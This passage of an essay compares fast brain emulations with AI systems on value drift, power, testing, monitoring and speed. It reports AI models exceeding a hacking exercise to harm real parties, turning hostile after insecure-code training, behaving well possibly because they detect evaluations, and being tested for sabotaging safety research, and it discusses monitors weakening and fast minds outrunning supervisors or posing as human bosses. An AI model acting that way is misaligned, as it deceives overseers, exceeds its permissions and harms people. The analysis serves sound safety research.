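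An emulation with a fault in the same area might pass every test of its work, which is the problem Bostrom worried about. Testers could ask the volunteer about such dilemmas before the scan and ask the emulation the same questions afterwards. They would probably notice a large loss of feeling but might miss a small one, and an emulation that remembered the volunteer's answers could repeat them.

Building an emulation might also take so much adjustment that the result is not a copy of any particular person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she can hardly think, and they adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years until she has a human kind of mind. Choosing kind volunteers would not guarantee much about her character, because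 the adjustments could shape it as much as the scans did.

Owners would also edit emulations that already worked. Hanson expects only limited tweaks to be possible, but the economy he describes has about 1,000 useful ones to choose from. Suppose an owner makes 100 slightly altered copies, keeps the best worker, and repeats this ten times. If one unit is the typical effect of a single alteration on a trait, the best of 100 copies is about 2.5 units better at the job, so ten rounds add about 25 units of ability. Even if ability and compassion are unrelated, the emulation's compassion will typically end up about three units higher or lower than it began. If the two have a correlation of −0.2, compassion will also tend to fall by about five units.

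An owner who tested only the copies' work would see it steadily improve. Testing for compassion in every round would help, as long as the tests didn't favour copies that were merely good at seeming compassionate.

### Centuries in a few months

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation lives through 300 subjective years in 110 days. Nobody has lived that long, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary lives. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared personality tests that 1,795 Americans took as teenagers and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.31, so how someone compared with their classmates at 16 only modestly predicted how they compared at 66. Some of that change is just growing up, so an emulation that started as an adult would probably change less, but it would live through its first 50 years in 18 days.

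Changes in values need not be for the worse. Hanson expects most working emulations to be at least 50 subjective years old, and notes that older people tend to be more trusting and agreeable and to lie and commit crimes less often. But those people aged among families, neighbours and employers who expected decent behaviour. An emulation that spent the same number of years giving orders to copies of itself might change differently.

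Hanson argues that minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, by analogy with other complex systems, which adapt so closely to one environment that they can no longer adapt to another. Bradley and Saad's Emma also works much worse after about 100 subjective years, but they assume this for their story. Studies of old people can't show whether long experience alone makes minds inflexible, because old people also have ageing brain cells and blood vessels, which an emulation need not have.

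If Hanson is right, inflexibility could make an emulation safer, since a kind mind that can hardly change may stay kind. But it would be slow to notice that it had been wrong, or that an old policy had begun to hurt people. If it were a ruler, the competition that would force an inflexible worker to retire might not remove it.

### Living apart from slower people

A fast emulation would find it hard to keep up friendships with biological humans. Suppose it runs at human speed for an hour a day to talk with them, and at 1,000 times human speed for the other 23 hours. Between conversations, it spends more than two and a half subjective years without them. To spend a tenth of its subjective life with them, it would have to run at human speed for 99 percent of the calendar day, and its average speed would fall to about 10 times human speed.

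A fast emulation need not be lonely, because other fast emulations could keep it company. But a small group cut off from everyone else may turn against outsiders. Starting in 2010, six men spent 520 days sealed inside a mock spacecraft in Moscow for the Mars-500 experiment. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) found that the crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. One man had symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two had no noticeable trouble.

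Six carefully chosen men are a very small sample, and mission control gave them orders, which can cause arguments in any setting. But humans supervising an emulation would be in much the same position as mission control, except that their replies would take far longer to arrive from the emulation's perspective.

### Going back to a saved state

The obvious remedy for a mind that has changed is to restore an earlier version of it. Hanson thinks an emulation could afford to save a copy of itself at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. Its supervisors would have plenty of versions to choose from, but they would struggle to know when to restore one. At that speed, supervisors who met once a week would check on the emulation once every 19 subjective years.

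To help judge whether an emulation's values had changed, people could wake a copy saved before it gained power and ask what it thought of its later self. Hanson describes a sealed "safe" in which copies can examine secret information and send out only a yes or a no, so the earlier self could look at everything without leaking it. It would know its old values better than any outsider. But the later self would know exactly how to persuade it, having had centuries to practise.

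Someone also has to control the saved versions. An emulation that controlled its own saved versions would have little reason to go back once its values had changed, because its old values would now seem mistaken to it. A company might restore whichever version made the most money. The company in Bradley and Saad's story often returns Emma to earlier states because they are more productive. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

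Whoever chooses which version of an emulation to restore also chooses its values, so people would have to trust the company or government making that choice as well as the emulation. Several independent groups could share control, each able to demand a restoration. But a restoration also erases experience, and a group that feared a rival would be reluctant to lose 50 subjective years of it.

### Experiments on power

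Values that lasted through centuries of quiet work might still change once their holder gained power over others. Much of the evidence that power changes people comes from short experiments, and later work has cast doubt on some of the best known.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Thirty-three percent of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it faced the right way for themselves but backwards for anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. Galinsky's team concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

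*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the test in person and online. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference. The overall odds ratio in the replications was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The original study's percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6.

Another of Galinsky's experiments held up even worse when it was repeated. After the same kind of recall task, 42 students read about a colleague who had eaten a bad meal at a restaurant that a friend recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm, and the difference between the groups was 0.77 standard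 deviations. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, at 20 sites and online, and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations).

Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) replied in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* that recalling power has less effect, or even the opposite effect, when the memory is hard to bring to mind. That could explain some failures to replicate the effect. But Ebersole and colleagues had found no sign of a larger effect among people who wrote more about their memory, though length is only a rough measure of how easily a memory came to mind.

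Remembering power for a few minutes is very different from having it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people power over real money. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly picked 162 as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could take 50 more points, which left the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders also had the option of taking 150 more, which left the follower with 180 fewer. Bendahan and colleagues varied how many followers and options each leader had.

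| Followers | Options | Estimated chance of a selfish choice | Chance if leaders chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 50% |

Leaders with more power were clearly more selfish, but power may not be the whole reason. Adding the fourth option meant that two of the four options were selfish instead of one of three, and the new option offered three times as much extra money. When leaders had three followers instead of one, the followers' total loss stayed the same, so each lost only a third as much. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from three people than a lot from one.

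Before a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent chose the selfish option. They told the leaders in the experiment this result, then gave some of them more power in two steps. Leaders who had scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. This weakens the case for trying to solve the problem by emulating an honest person.

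Selfish choices were most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. An emulation would have no glands, so its makers would have to decide how much of each hormone to simulate, perhaps without knowing how that would affect its behaviour.

A similar experiment separates the two kinds of power more clearly. It involved 445 students, 177 of them leaders, according to *Does power corrupt the mind?*, a summary from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. The full paper, Giurge and colleagues' *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), reports that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, while those with more options behaved more selfishly. An emulation in charge of thousands of others would have many followers and many options.

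Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how much power changes people. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 813 samples, totaling 269,534 participants. It supports the theory that power draws people's attention to rewards, improves their mood and makes them less inhibited. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The effect depended partly on whether participants could be seen by other people.

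Both findings could be true, because people with fewer inhibitions do more of what they already wanted to do, and some of them want to help. But Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) points out that even a large review exaggerates an effect when researchers publish mainly their successful small studies. That criticism applies to experiments that use memories or hints to put people in a certain frame of mind, so it is a particular problem for the recall studies. The experiments with real money deserve more weight, though they tested business students sharing out about $15 each, who are in a very different position from rulers.

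### Long rule, and how far the evidence reaches

Actual rulers provide evidence about much greater power, but researchers can't assign rulers to countries at random, so causes are harder to identify. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that economies tended to do worse the longer the same leader stayed in office, mainly in developing countries. Long rule may have changed those leaders for the worse, their officials may have stopped bringing them bad news, or the harshest leaders may have lasted longest because nobody dared to remove them. The second explanation is also a concern for emulations, because their subordinates could withhold bad news too.

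All of this evidence covers very little of a fast emulation's life.

| Human experience | How long it lasted | The same subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment | About 15 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
| Louis XIV's reign, the longest of any monarch | 72 years | 26 days |
| The longest confirmed human life | 122 years | 45 days |

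After a month and a half, an emulation that started as a newborn would be older than any person has ever been, and one that started as an adult would reach that age sooner. Evidence from people gives some reason to expect its behaviour to change in the first days and weeks, especially if it has subordinates who cannot refuse its orders, but we can only extrapolate about later changes. The emulation would also think faster than its human rivals, a kind of power that no king, including Louis XIV, ever had.

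### What AI systems inherit

A language model also gets something from people, but through their writing, which it learns to predict in the first stage of training. To predict what cruel or kind characters will say, it has to learn how cruel and kind people talk. At this stage it can write like almost anyone. The rewards in later training then make one character, usually a helpful assistant, far more likely to appear.

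Language models pick up human prejudices. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models that had been through only the first stage of training were warmer about "we" and more hostile about "they", much as people are. Only some of the models with further training showed the same bias.

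Later training can also create biases that people don't have. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. Most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could give opposite advice depending on whether they were asked about acting or about refraining. The researchers compared models before and after this training and concluded that the bias probably came from turning them into chatbots.

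A small amount of training can greatly change a model's character. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A decent human programmer seems unlikely to develop such views from writing insecure code.

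A person's kindness depends on innate drives and on habits built up over decades, and a good emulation would have both. An AI model has learned to describe and imitate kindness, and later training makes it act kindly more often, but that behaviour may be much easier to undo than an emulation's kindness.

Time is less of a threat to an AI's values, however, because its weights don't change while it works. Its behaviour can shift during a very long job, as its own earlier output fills more of the text it works from, but the next instance starts fresh. A model's values change mainly when its developer trains a new version, which happens at the speed of human organisations and gives people a chance to test the result before release.

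### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Those tests are becoming harder to interpret. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models have behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models realising they are in a test.

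Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, show why it is hard to tell whether an AI's values will last. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal states, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports the results. In 43 percent of the test transcripts, the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested with something it chose to do, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

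These figures don't show that the model was pretending. In its written principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and Claude may do so. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in three of 100 tests and suspects it is being tested in 95 of them. Its failure rate in the five tests it took for real situations could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent, depending on how many of the three failures happened there. The overall rate is 3 percent regardless, so testers need to report the two groups separately. Even then, five cases are far too few to be reassuring.

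In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested how well the models could tell such simulations from real use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may be aware they are being tested more often than the company believes.

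Emulations would cause the same problem. Hanson expects them to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, and thinks that an emulation in an unusual situation will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. This helps as long as the emulation remains uncertain. But an emulation about to seize power might have centuries to look for proof that its world was real, and once it found some, nobody could use its good record in simulations to predict what it would do next.

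### Examining and correcting each kind of mind

Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, which is a great help to anyone monitoring them. Developers commonly have another AI review this text along with the system's actions. An emulation could think silently, as people do. Hanson suggests that emulations could read one another's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would presumably work best between copies of the same person, but the copy doing the reading might share the fault it was looking for.

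The advantage of AI may be shrinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

AI is also easier to correct than an emulation. A developer can ask a model the same thousand questions before and after retraining to see what has changed, though Betley's experiment shows that a narrow change can have wide effects. The operators of an emulation could restore an old version, or try to teach and persuade the current one, but they could not yet edit its character directly, because nobody knows which of a brain's 100 trillion connections to alter to make someone less vengeful.

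Emma's makers might also have no right to use the standard methods for making a mind safe. Bradley and Saad argue that making a mind safe could easily involve treating it in ways that would be terrible if done to a person, and Emma's makers use most of those methods.

| What the company does to Emma | What Bradley and Saad call it |
|---|---|
| Lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she does | Deception |
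| Monitors her behaviour and thoughts constantly | Surveillance |
| Erases beliefs and goals it doesn't want | Brainwashing |
| Tests her under betrayal and bereavement | Infliction of suffering |
| Deletes copies | Destruction |
| Keeps her in closed virtual worlds | Confinement |
| Limits her abilities | Stunting |

They add that the company wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her work without pay or free consent, and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

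The company might reply that Emma's life is good on the whole, or that it could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that a gift doesn't cancel a wrong, and that giving a later Emma pleasure does nothing for the earlier Emmas the company deleted. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race they fear.

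Saving copies instead of deleting them doesn't solve the problem either. The company would have to decide how often to save Emma, and would end up with a growing collection of people it had to keep forever or eventually destroy. It could instead shape her to want the treatment, but it would need her consent before it started. Her consent would also have to be informed, but many of the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

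These objections apply most strongly to Emma, who has no single original. An emulation of one volunteer would remember agreeing to the project. People already take part in psychology experiments knowing that the researchers may mislead them, so a volunteer could reasonably agree in advance to surveillance and staged tests. It is much less clear that anyone can agree in advance to let a company rewrite their values, because the emulation may later object for good reasons that the volunteer never considered.

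Bradley and Saad extend their argument to near-future AI agents, claiming only that some will have a real enough chance of being conscious to deserve moral consideration. Even a small chance matters when the numbers are large. One stage of Emma's testing lasts about ten million subjective years. If there is a 1 percent chance that she has interests like a person's, that stage is equivalent in expectation to testing a person for 100,000 years, or about 1,250 human lifetimes.

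Still, an emulation's claim to moral protection is much stronger than an AI model's, because it would have the same kind of mind as people, and everyone agrees it is wrong to brainwash people. Developers today need only their employer's permission to retrain an AI model. A closer resemblance to the person copied would give people more reason to trust an emulation at the start, but it would also further limit what they could rightly do to check whether that trust was still justified. Even restoring an old version, which might be the mildest correction available, would erase the person the emulation had since become.

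## Which lessons about speed carry over from emulations to AI

Long before anyone could buy a fast AI, Hanson worked out why emulations would pay for speed. Keith Henson, an engineer, had predicted that competition for sexual partners would make emulations run as fast as physically possible. Hanson replied that they would buy speed only where it was worth the price. He listed seven reasons to buy it: keeping up with physical machinery, matching the speed of the people one talks to, avoiding communication delays, winning races, out-thinking others in an argument, doing linked tasks in one mind, and shortening rest. Some of these would apply to any fast mind, but others depend on getting tired or impatient as people do.

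### Hanson's reasons applied to AI

A mind that controls a body has to react about as fast as the body can move. Human limbs swing in a fraction of a second, and our brains react on the same timescale. Smaller bodies move faster, so Hanson calculates that an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weak to it, because falling its own height would take 14 subjective seconds.

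The same physics applies to AI, but engineers can divide the control of a robot between programs. A small program can adjust the motors thousands of times a second, while a large, slow model decides only where the robot should go. An emulation could use such a program too, and its speed would then not have to match its body's.

Emulations that often talked to each other would want to think at the same rate. Hanson therefore expects their speeds to settle into a few standard classes, each about eight times faster than the one below. When someone in a slower class talked for ten seconds, a listener one class up would experience a wait of about 80 seconds. This would be a problem mostly because emulations would get impatient, as humans do. An AI doesn't get bored, and its provider can use the processors for another customer while it waits. But the delay still slows the work. If two minds take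 turns on a job and each does half the thinking, speeding up one of them can at most halve the total time, whether they are emulations or AIs.

Winning a race depends on speed alone. Hanson expects owners to pay for speed even without a rival if a project would otherwise take a large fraction of the economy's doubling time. If the economy doubled every four weeks, it would grow 67 million-fold during a two-year project. At 1,000 times human speed, the project would take less than 18 hours. AI companies have a weaker form of this motive, because newer models can make a slow project pointless before it is finished. But many jobs have a deadline, and finishing them much earlier earns little extra.

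Out-thinking others also depends only on speed, as long as more thinking keeps improving the argument. Hanson calls these gains private because one side's gain in a negotiation is often the other's loss.

Two closely linked tasks can be done by two minds that keep consulting each other or by one mind running twice as fast. The single mind saves the time spent consulting, but it has to switch between tasks and may be less skilled at one of them. Hanson expects emulated managers and programmers to run fast for this reason, and thinks a very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime on a single piece of software. The case for using one fast mind seems even stronger for AI, because a language model has already learned many trades and so loses less by taking on a second task. In experiments with conflicting changes to a program, one agent did far better than two, which suggests that a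 model may also gain a lot from doing both tasks itself.

Emulations could gain working time by running faster while they rest, but this lesson does not carry over to AI, which can work without rest. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. If an emulation worked at human speed and rested at 1,000 times that speed, its 12 hours of rest would take 43 seconds.

### How far apart fast minds can be

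People find a conversation awkward when replies take noticeably longer to arrive than their own reaction time, which is roughly a tenth of a second. At 1,000 times human speed, a tenth of a subjective second is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time. A remark and its reply have to cover the distance twice, so the two speakers must be within 15 kilometres of each other. For a speedup factor of *k*, the limit is

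15,000 kilometres / *k*.

| Speedup factor | Greatest distance for natural conversation | Subjective delay between London and Paris, there and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 kilometres | 0.002 seconds |
| 100 | 150 kilometres | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 kilometres | 2.3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.5 kilometres | 23 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 38 minutes |

These figures are for signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum. Optical fibre carries them at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the 15 kilometres to 10.

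Hanson concludes that emulations slower than about 1,000 times human speed could interact across a whole city without moving their hardware, while faster ones would have to crowd together. He also expects a firm's top speeds to fall as the firm spreads out. But signal delays would only make conversation less comfortable. At 1,000 times human speed, the delay between London and Paris would feel much like the delay between the Earth and the Moon, which astronauts managed. Emulations could also write to each other.

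AI systems already do that, so they largely escape this limit. How much the delay slows them depends on how long they spend writing. A message sent through fibre to the other side of the world and its reply take at least 0.2 seconds in transit. Claude Fable 5.2 needs about six seconds to write 500 tokens at its standard speed, so the delay adds about 3 percent. A model that wrote 10,000 tokens per second would finish in 0.05 seconds and then spend four-fifths of the total time waiting. It could do other work in the meantime, unless its next step depended on the reply.

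Distance also limits the size of a single mind. In *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, Henson doubts that widely scattered computers could form one mind, because each part would have outdated information about the others. The same is true of AI. If engineers split every layer of a 100-layer model between London and Paris, each layer would have to wait for a signal to cross, and the model could write no more than six tokens per second. Only emulations have a reason to live near their friends, but fast minds of both kinds have to be compact.

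### Fast, rich and opaque bosses

Hanson combines these reasons to forecast a very unequal workplace, where one very fast boss replaces a thousand managers. Line managers would briefly move to faster hardware for meetings. The boss would be rich enough to own much of the firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. Subordinates might have to let the boss observe their emotions directly, while the boss hid its own.

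It is not obvious why only the boss should be fast. In one of Hanson's examples, 256 workers and 64 line managers run at human speed under a boss who runs at 21 times human speed. The firm could do the same amount of work with 16 workers, four line managers and one boss, all running at 16 times human speed. It would need about the same processing power but store only 21 minds instead of 321. Hanson's arrangement makes more sense if the work needs many different specialists, or if it is expensive to house hardware close enough together for fast conversation.

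A fast coordinator can also be worthwhile in a team of AI agents. Suppose 20 agents wait ten minutes while a coordinator plans, and then work for 50 minutes. Running only the coordinator in a fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price per token, would cut the total time from 60 minutes to 54. If all 21 agents used the same number of tokens, the bill would rise by less than 5 percent. But the owner might do better with the most capable coordinator, even if it was slow, because a bad plan would waste the other agents' time.

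The boss's wealth does not carry over to AI while the law prevents AI systems from owning anything. Whoever owns or rents the system collects the gains from its speed, but still has to worry that its goals may differ from their own. Status also seems specific to emulations. Hanson expects their speed classes to become social classes, but nobody gives an instance of an AI model higher status for running in fast mode.

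The emulated bosses Hanson describes would be opaque partly because people in competitive roles hide their feelings. AI has no such custom, but a fast AI is hard to follow because it produces so much. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need more than 14 hours to read what Fable 5.2 can write in an hour, and more than five days of non-stop reading for an hour of output from GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode. Another AI could read all of it, but people would then have to trust that AI.

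### What extra thinking time buys

Chess gives the clearest measurements of how much better a mind does with more time, because a program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has half as long to think. Players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore gives an average score of 64 percent.

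In 2016 a forum user, fastgm, published the results of such matches for the program Komodo 9.3 in *Doubling of time control*. In the first match, one copy had ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the other had twice as long. Each later match doubled both copies' times, so thinking time increased 256-fold over the eight doublings. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a similar test of Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Obscuro's time rose from a sixteenth of a second per move to 16 seconds, also a 256-fold increase. The table converts Obscuro's match scores to Elo points.

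| Doubling of thinking time | Komodo's gain in ordinary chess | Obscuro's gain in Fog of War chess |
|---|---|---|
| First | 144 | 44 |
| Second | 133 | 45 |
| Third | 112 | 47 |
| Fourth | 101 | 28 |
| Fifth | 93 | 26 |
| Sixth | 73 | 16 |
| Seventh | 59 | 17 |
| Eighth | 51 | 16 |
| Total | 766 | 239 |

In both ordinary chess and Fog of War chess, the last doubling of thinking time added only about a third as much as the first. With 256 times as long to think, a program should score about 99 percent against its original self in ordinary chess, but only 80 percent in Fog of War chess, where more thinking can't reveal the hidden pieces. Wars and negotiations also involve much hidden information, so the lower figure may be a better guide to them, although a comparison of two different programs is weak evidence.

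In *Doubling of time control*, two other forum users, duncan and Laskos, discussed when extra time would stop helping altogether. Laskos first suggested a particular rating but later withdrew such general claims, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how one calculates ratings.

A recent chess program shows the same pattern. The neural network that Braun trained in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) scored 1,658 Elo when it played its first choice of move and 2,456 when it ran 100 searches per move. The next three tenfold increases in the number of searches added 469, 189 and 137 points.

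Better judgement can substitute for a lot of extra time. Braun also trained a network 13 times smaller, which needed 100,000 searches per move to play about as well as the larger one did with 1,000. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish chess project, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as the newer Stockfish 17 to match it in short games, and about 16 times as long in games six times longer. A fast mind with poor judgement may therefore fall further behind a better one when both have longer to think.

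*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that, over the longer history of computer chess, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 242 Elo points. Each further gain of that size thus took another tenfold increase.

Language models also gain less and less from extra thinking. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length of a model's reasoning, so each doubling of the length added about the same amount of accuracy. *GIM* (2026) compared models at different thinking levels on a test of general reasoning. On spatial problems, the step from low to medium would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 60 percent. For GPT 5.4 Pro, the step to the highest level would raise a 50 percent chance to only about 50.3 percent. Extra thinking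 can even do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandoned correct answers as they reasoned for longer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested whether more thinking could make up for a weaker model. They gave five low-cost models up to four times the budget of a single answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On mathematics problems, the best low-cost model improved from 77 to 87 percent, while Opus scored 95 percent and cost less per problem. On tasks that required several apps, the same low-cost model improved from 49 to 51 percent at best, while Opus scored 93. On programming, however, the low-cost model beat Opus by 99 percent to 93 without any extra budget.

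These programs and models don't learn while they think. An emulation given 1,000 times as long to think could spend years studying the subject, so its returns from extra time might diminish more slowly, at least until its mind became inflexible. An AI would need further training to get a similar benefit. Nobody can yet measure how large the difference would be.

### Critch's argument and the pace of the physical world

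Critch's slow-motion argument considers an extreme case, in which AI thinks ten million times faster than people. The figure is based on how much faster transistors can switch than brain cells fire. In one calendar year, such an AI civilisation would have ten million subjective years to make decisions. Humans would seem almost motionless to it, and it might use them for materials with as little concern as people show for plants. Critch prefers this picture to a detailed story of disaster because people who hear a single story tend to think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying.

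To illustrate the difference, he shows a slow-motion video that he says is slowed about 100 times. One reader worked out from the frame rates that the true figure was probably 26, which is close to how much faster Fable 5.2 writes than people speak. The figure of ten million has the same problem as comparisons based on clock speed, but the argument doesn't depend on such a large number and applies equally to emulations and AI.

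A more serious objection is that ten million years of thinking would not bring ten million years of action, because experiments, construction and court cases would still take calendar time. Machines also don't speed up with the minds that control them. Moving a drone 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

Suppose a new weapon needs two years of design and six months of construction. A team working at human speed would take two and a half years. A team running at 1,000 times human speed would take six months and 18 hours, and at a million times, six months and one minute. Once design takes only hours, speeding up construction would save far more time than speeding up thought any further.

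A fast mind could also choose plans that need little construction. Another of Critch's readers imagines one earning money from online jobs, founding a company and hiring people by telephone while posing as a boss who is always travelling. The employees would work at human speed, but one fast mind could direct many of them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, accepts that physical work will slow AI research but still predicts that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper estimates that this would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, because discoveries get harder over time and researchers often duplicate one another's work. It raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, effort grows ten million-fold.

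The paper gives several reasons why physical bottlenecks might not slow progress more than its tenfold allowance assumes. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing its results, and robots could later run more experiments. These are good reasons to expect faster research, but the tenfold allowance is a guess. Average progress is also a poor measure of power. For example, ten years of progress in mathematics would not build a fleet of drones, but it might break the codes that protect one.

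Hanson thinks the speed of emulations would add little to economic growth. Their economy would grow quickly mainly because factories could make new workers as fast as they made other machines. If he is right, speed affects who gets ahead more than how fast the whole economy grows. The same would be true of AI, because it can also add workers by building more hardware.

### When events move faster than people can react

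Slow construction gives people some protection, but people also make decisions slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what would have happened if the technology and events of the past century had been squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper compares this to the century running at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

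AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses the example of a car to make a similar point: brakes can't prevent a crash if the driver has no time to react. AI may make technology and society change very quickly. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so they lose control as changes speed up. Eventually, human choices might hardly affect what happens. The argument's conclusion is that a future that people don't steer will probably be bad for them.

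If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has had the equivalent of nearly a week. Fable 5.2 could write 36,000 words in those ten minutes, though it might need only one command to do serious damage.

Events could also move too fast for people even without fast minds. AI Impacts suggests that new AI systems, new weapons or social changes might arrive faster than society can adapt, and a very large number of slow minds working in parallel could also cause that. It quotes Joe Carlsmith, who worries that there may be little calendar time between the first serious warnings and far more capable AI. People would then have little chance to act on the warnings.

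AI Impacts also lists objections to this argument. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and it is unclear how much civilisation's survival has depended on deliberate steering. The argument also seems to justify worrying about many other technologies. Another objection is that AI would help people detect and respond to dangers faster. This objection seems the most useful, but people would have to trust a fast mind with their safety. Owners could instead make fast minds wait for approval before doing anything hard to undo, but waiting would put these owners at a disadvantage if their rivals did not wait too.

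The conclusion that a future outside human control would be bad is less convincing for emulations than for AI. Biological humans would lose control in both cases, but if emulations took over, minds with human memories would still be making the choices. That would be reassuring only if the emulations had kept values that other people could accept.

| Lesson about speed | Holds for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
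| The faster mind tends to win a race that is mostly thinking | Both | It finishes the same steps sooner |
| Experiments and construction limit what speed can achieve | Both | They keep calendar time |
| Speed is most valuable where others are waiting for a decision | Both | One delay holds up the whole team |
| Slow supervisors may react too late | Both | The fast mind can act before they notice |
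| Natural conversation at 1,000 times human speed requires partners within 15 kilometres | Emulations only | AI systems can exchange written messages and wait |
| Running sleep and leisure fast saves working time | Emulations only | AI systems don't need rest |
| Fast workers become rich and gain status | Emulations only | AI systems can't own property, and their speed gives them no social rank |
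| A faster setting may be less capable | AI only | Owners often gain speed by using a smaller model or less reasoning |
| Longer thinking on a job leaves no lasting skill without further training | AI only | Today's models keep their weights fixed while they work |
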